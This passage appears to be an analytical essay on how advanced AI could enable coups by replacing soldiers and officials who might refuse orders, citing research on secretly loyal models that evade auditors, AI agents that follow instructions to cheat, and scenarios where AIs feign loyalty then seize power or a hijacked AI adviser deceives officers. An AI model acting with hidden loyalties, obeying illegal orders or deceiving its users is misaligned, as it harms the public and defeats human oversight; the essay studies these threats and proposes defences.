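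The argument starts from an idea close to Robinson's theory of collaboration, applied to rulers at home. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

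Advanced AI could do the work of all these people, and its developers could train it to be loyal to a single person. A ruler would not have to win and keep its support, as he must with human supporters.

Refusal would then stop working as a check on a ruler's power. If soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, the ruler could send robots. If civil servants went on strike, AI systems could do their jobs. He could also replace the friends who had helped him take power, so they would have no hold over him.

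The loss is greater if the replacements are copies of one AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs twenty officers and each has a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If twenty copies of one AI hold those posts and always decide alike, with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 90%.

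Such a system could help a coup even if nobody built it for that purpose. Forethought imagines a government that buys military robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

### Would machines refuse?

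People have never reliably refused harmful orders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a scientist told people to give a stranger what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. Many obeyed to the end, though *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* points out that a clear majority did so in only some of the experiment's 24 versions.

The AI agents that Köbis and colleagues tested followed instructions to cheat much more often than the human participants did. They carried out about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully on tax and about 95% of those in the die-roll task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. According to CTech, University of Haifa researchers more recently repeated Milgram's experiment with AI models, and nearly 80% of them gave a simulated fatal shock that they later called immoral. A model may treat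 the simulation as fiction, so this is weaker evidence about what it would do with a real weapon.

Developers can make models refuse more often. Of the methods that Köbis and colleagues tried in the die-roll task, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction worked best, while vaguer reminders about honesty had little effect on most models. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that because people expect human subordinates to refuse plainly illegal orders, developers should build similar limits into AI subordinates. A well-trained model might even refuse such orders more reliably than a frightened conscript would.

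A conscript decides for himself whether to fire, but somebody else has to choose what a military AI may refuse to do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions that the company wanted to place on military uses of its AI. If a government writes the rules, the officials whom refusal ought to restrain decide which of their orders the machines may refuse, while if a company writes them, its unelected executives gain a veto over the army.

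### Secret loyalties

An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone other than its users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Such an AI would itself be the insider. A ministry might give it access to files and trust its advice, as Siraj-ud-Daulah trusted Mir Jafar with his cavalry, while it worked for a company executive or a foreign state. Mir Jafar commanded part of one army, but copies of the same disloyal model could work in every department.

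Such loyalties differ in scope. One model might take a single fixed action when a particular subject comes up. Another, much more like a human spy, might look for any chance to help its hidden master and choose the means itself.

Joe Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers can already train simple examples of secretly loyal AIs that escape detection by auditors who see only a model's answers. They also mention a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That case shows that a model can favour one person without telling its users, although it is far less serious than a coup.

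Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. A developer can examine a model's training data and test the model repeatedly, but this is little help if the person who wants the secret loyalty also controls the tests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want outside auditors to see training data and code, and governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers.

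A secretly loyal AI differs from one with hidden aims of its own because a human gave it that loyalty and can reveal it. But the two dangers can combine. Forethought warns that a plotter might use AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. His coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. He would unknowingly have been their most useful supporter, since he would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have refused to obey them.

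### What might keep people in a position to refuse

The coup argument depends on institutions handing important jobs to machines, and armies are cautious about doing this. Forethought accepts that full automation will take time, but replies that fear of a rival could rush the decision. It also notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a head of state might need to automate only a small part of the army. This reply is weaker than it looks, because soldiers who would not shoot at their comrades might be willing to shoot at robots.

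Laws could also prevent any one person from commanding enough machines, for example by requiring several officers to approve a major order. A determined leader might repeal such rules, but not quietly, and he could not change a supplier's contract by himself.

Rival AI systems offer another defence. If several companies have models of similar ability, one model can check another's work, and no plotter has sole access to the best advice. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks a company whose AI automated its own research might pull far ahead. Governments might also merge the projects for security. Even if none of this happens, rival systems protect a ministry only if it uses more than one.

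Physical dependence on human workers is the strongest obstacle for now, and workers could endanger a new ruler by striking after a coup. But most engineers would need to keep their own families warm, and the ruler could pay or threaten them.

Coup plotters might not need to replace people if they could control what those people believed. Forethought imagines an army whose officers mostly consult the same AI adviser. The plotters take control of it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Each officer can still refuse to go along, but thinks he would be refusing alone. An officer who called a friend in another regiment might learn that the claims were false, but the friend might also have been misled by the adviser.
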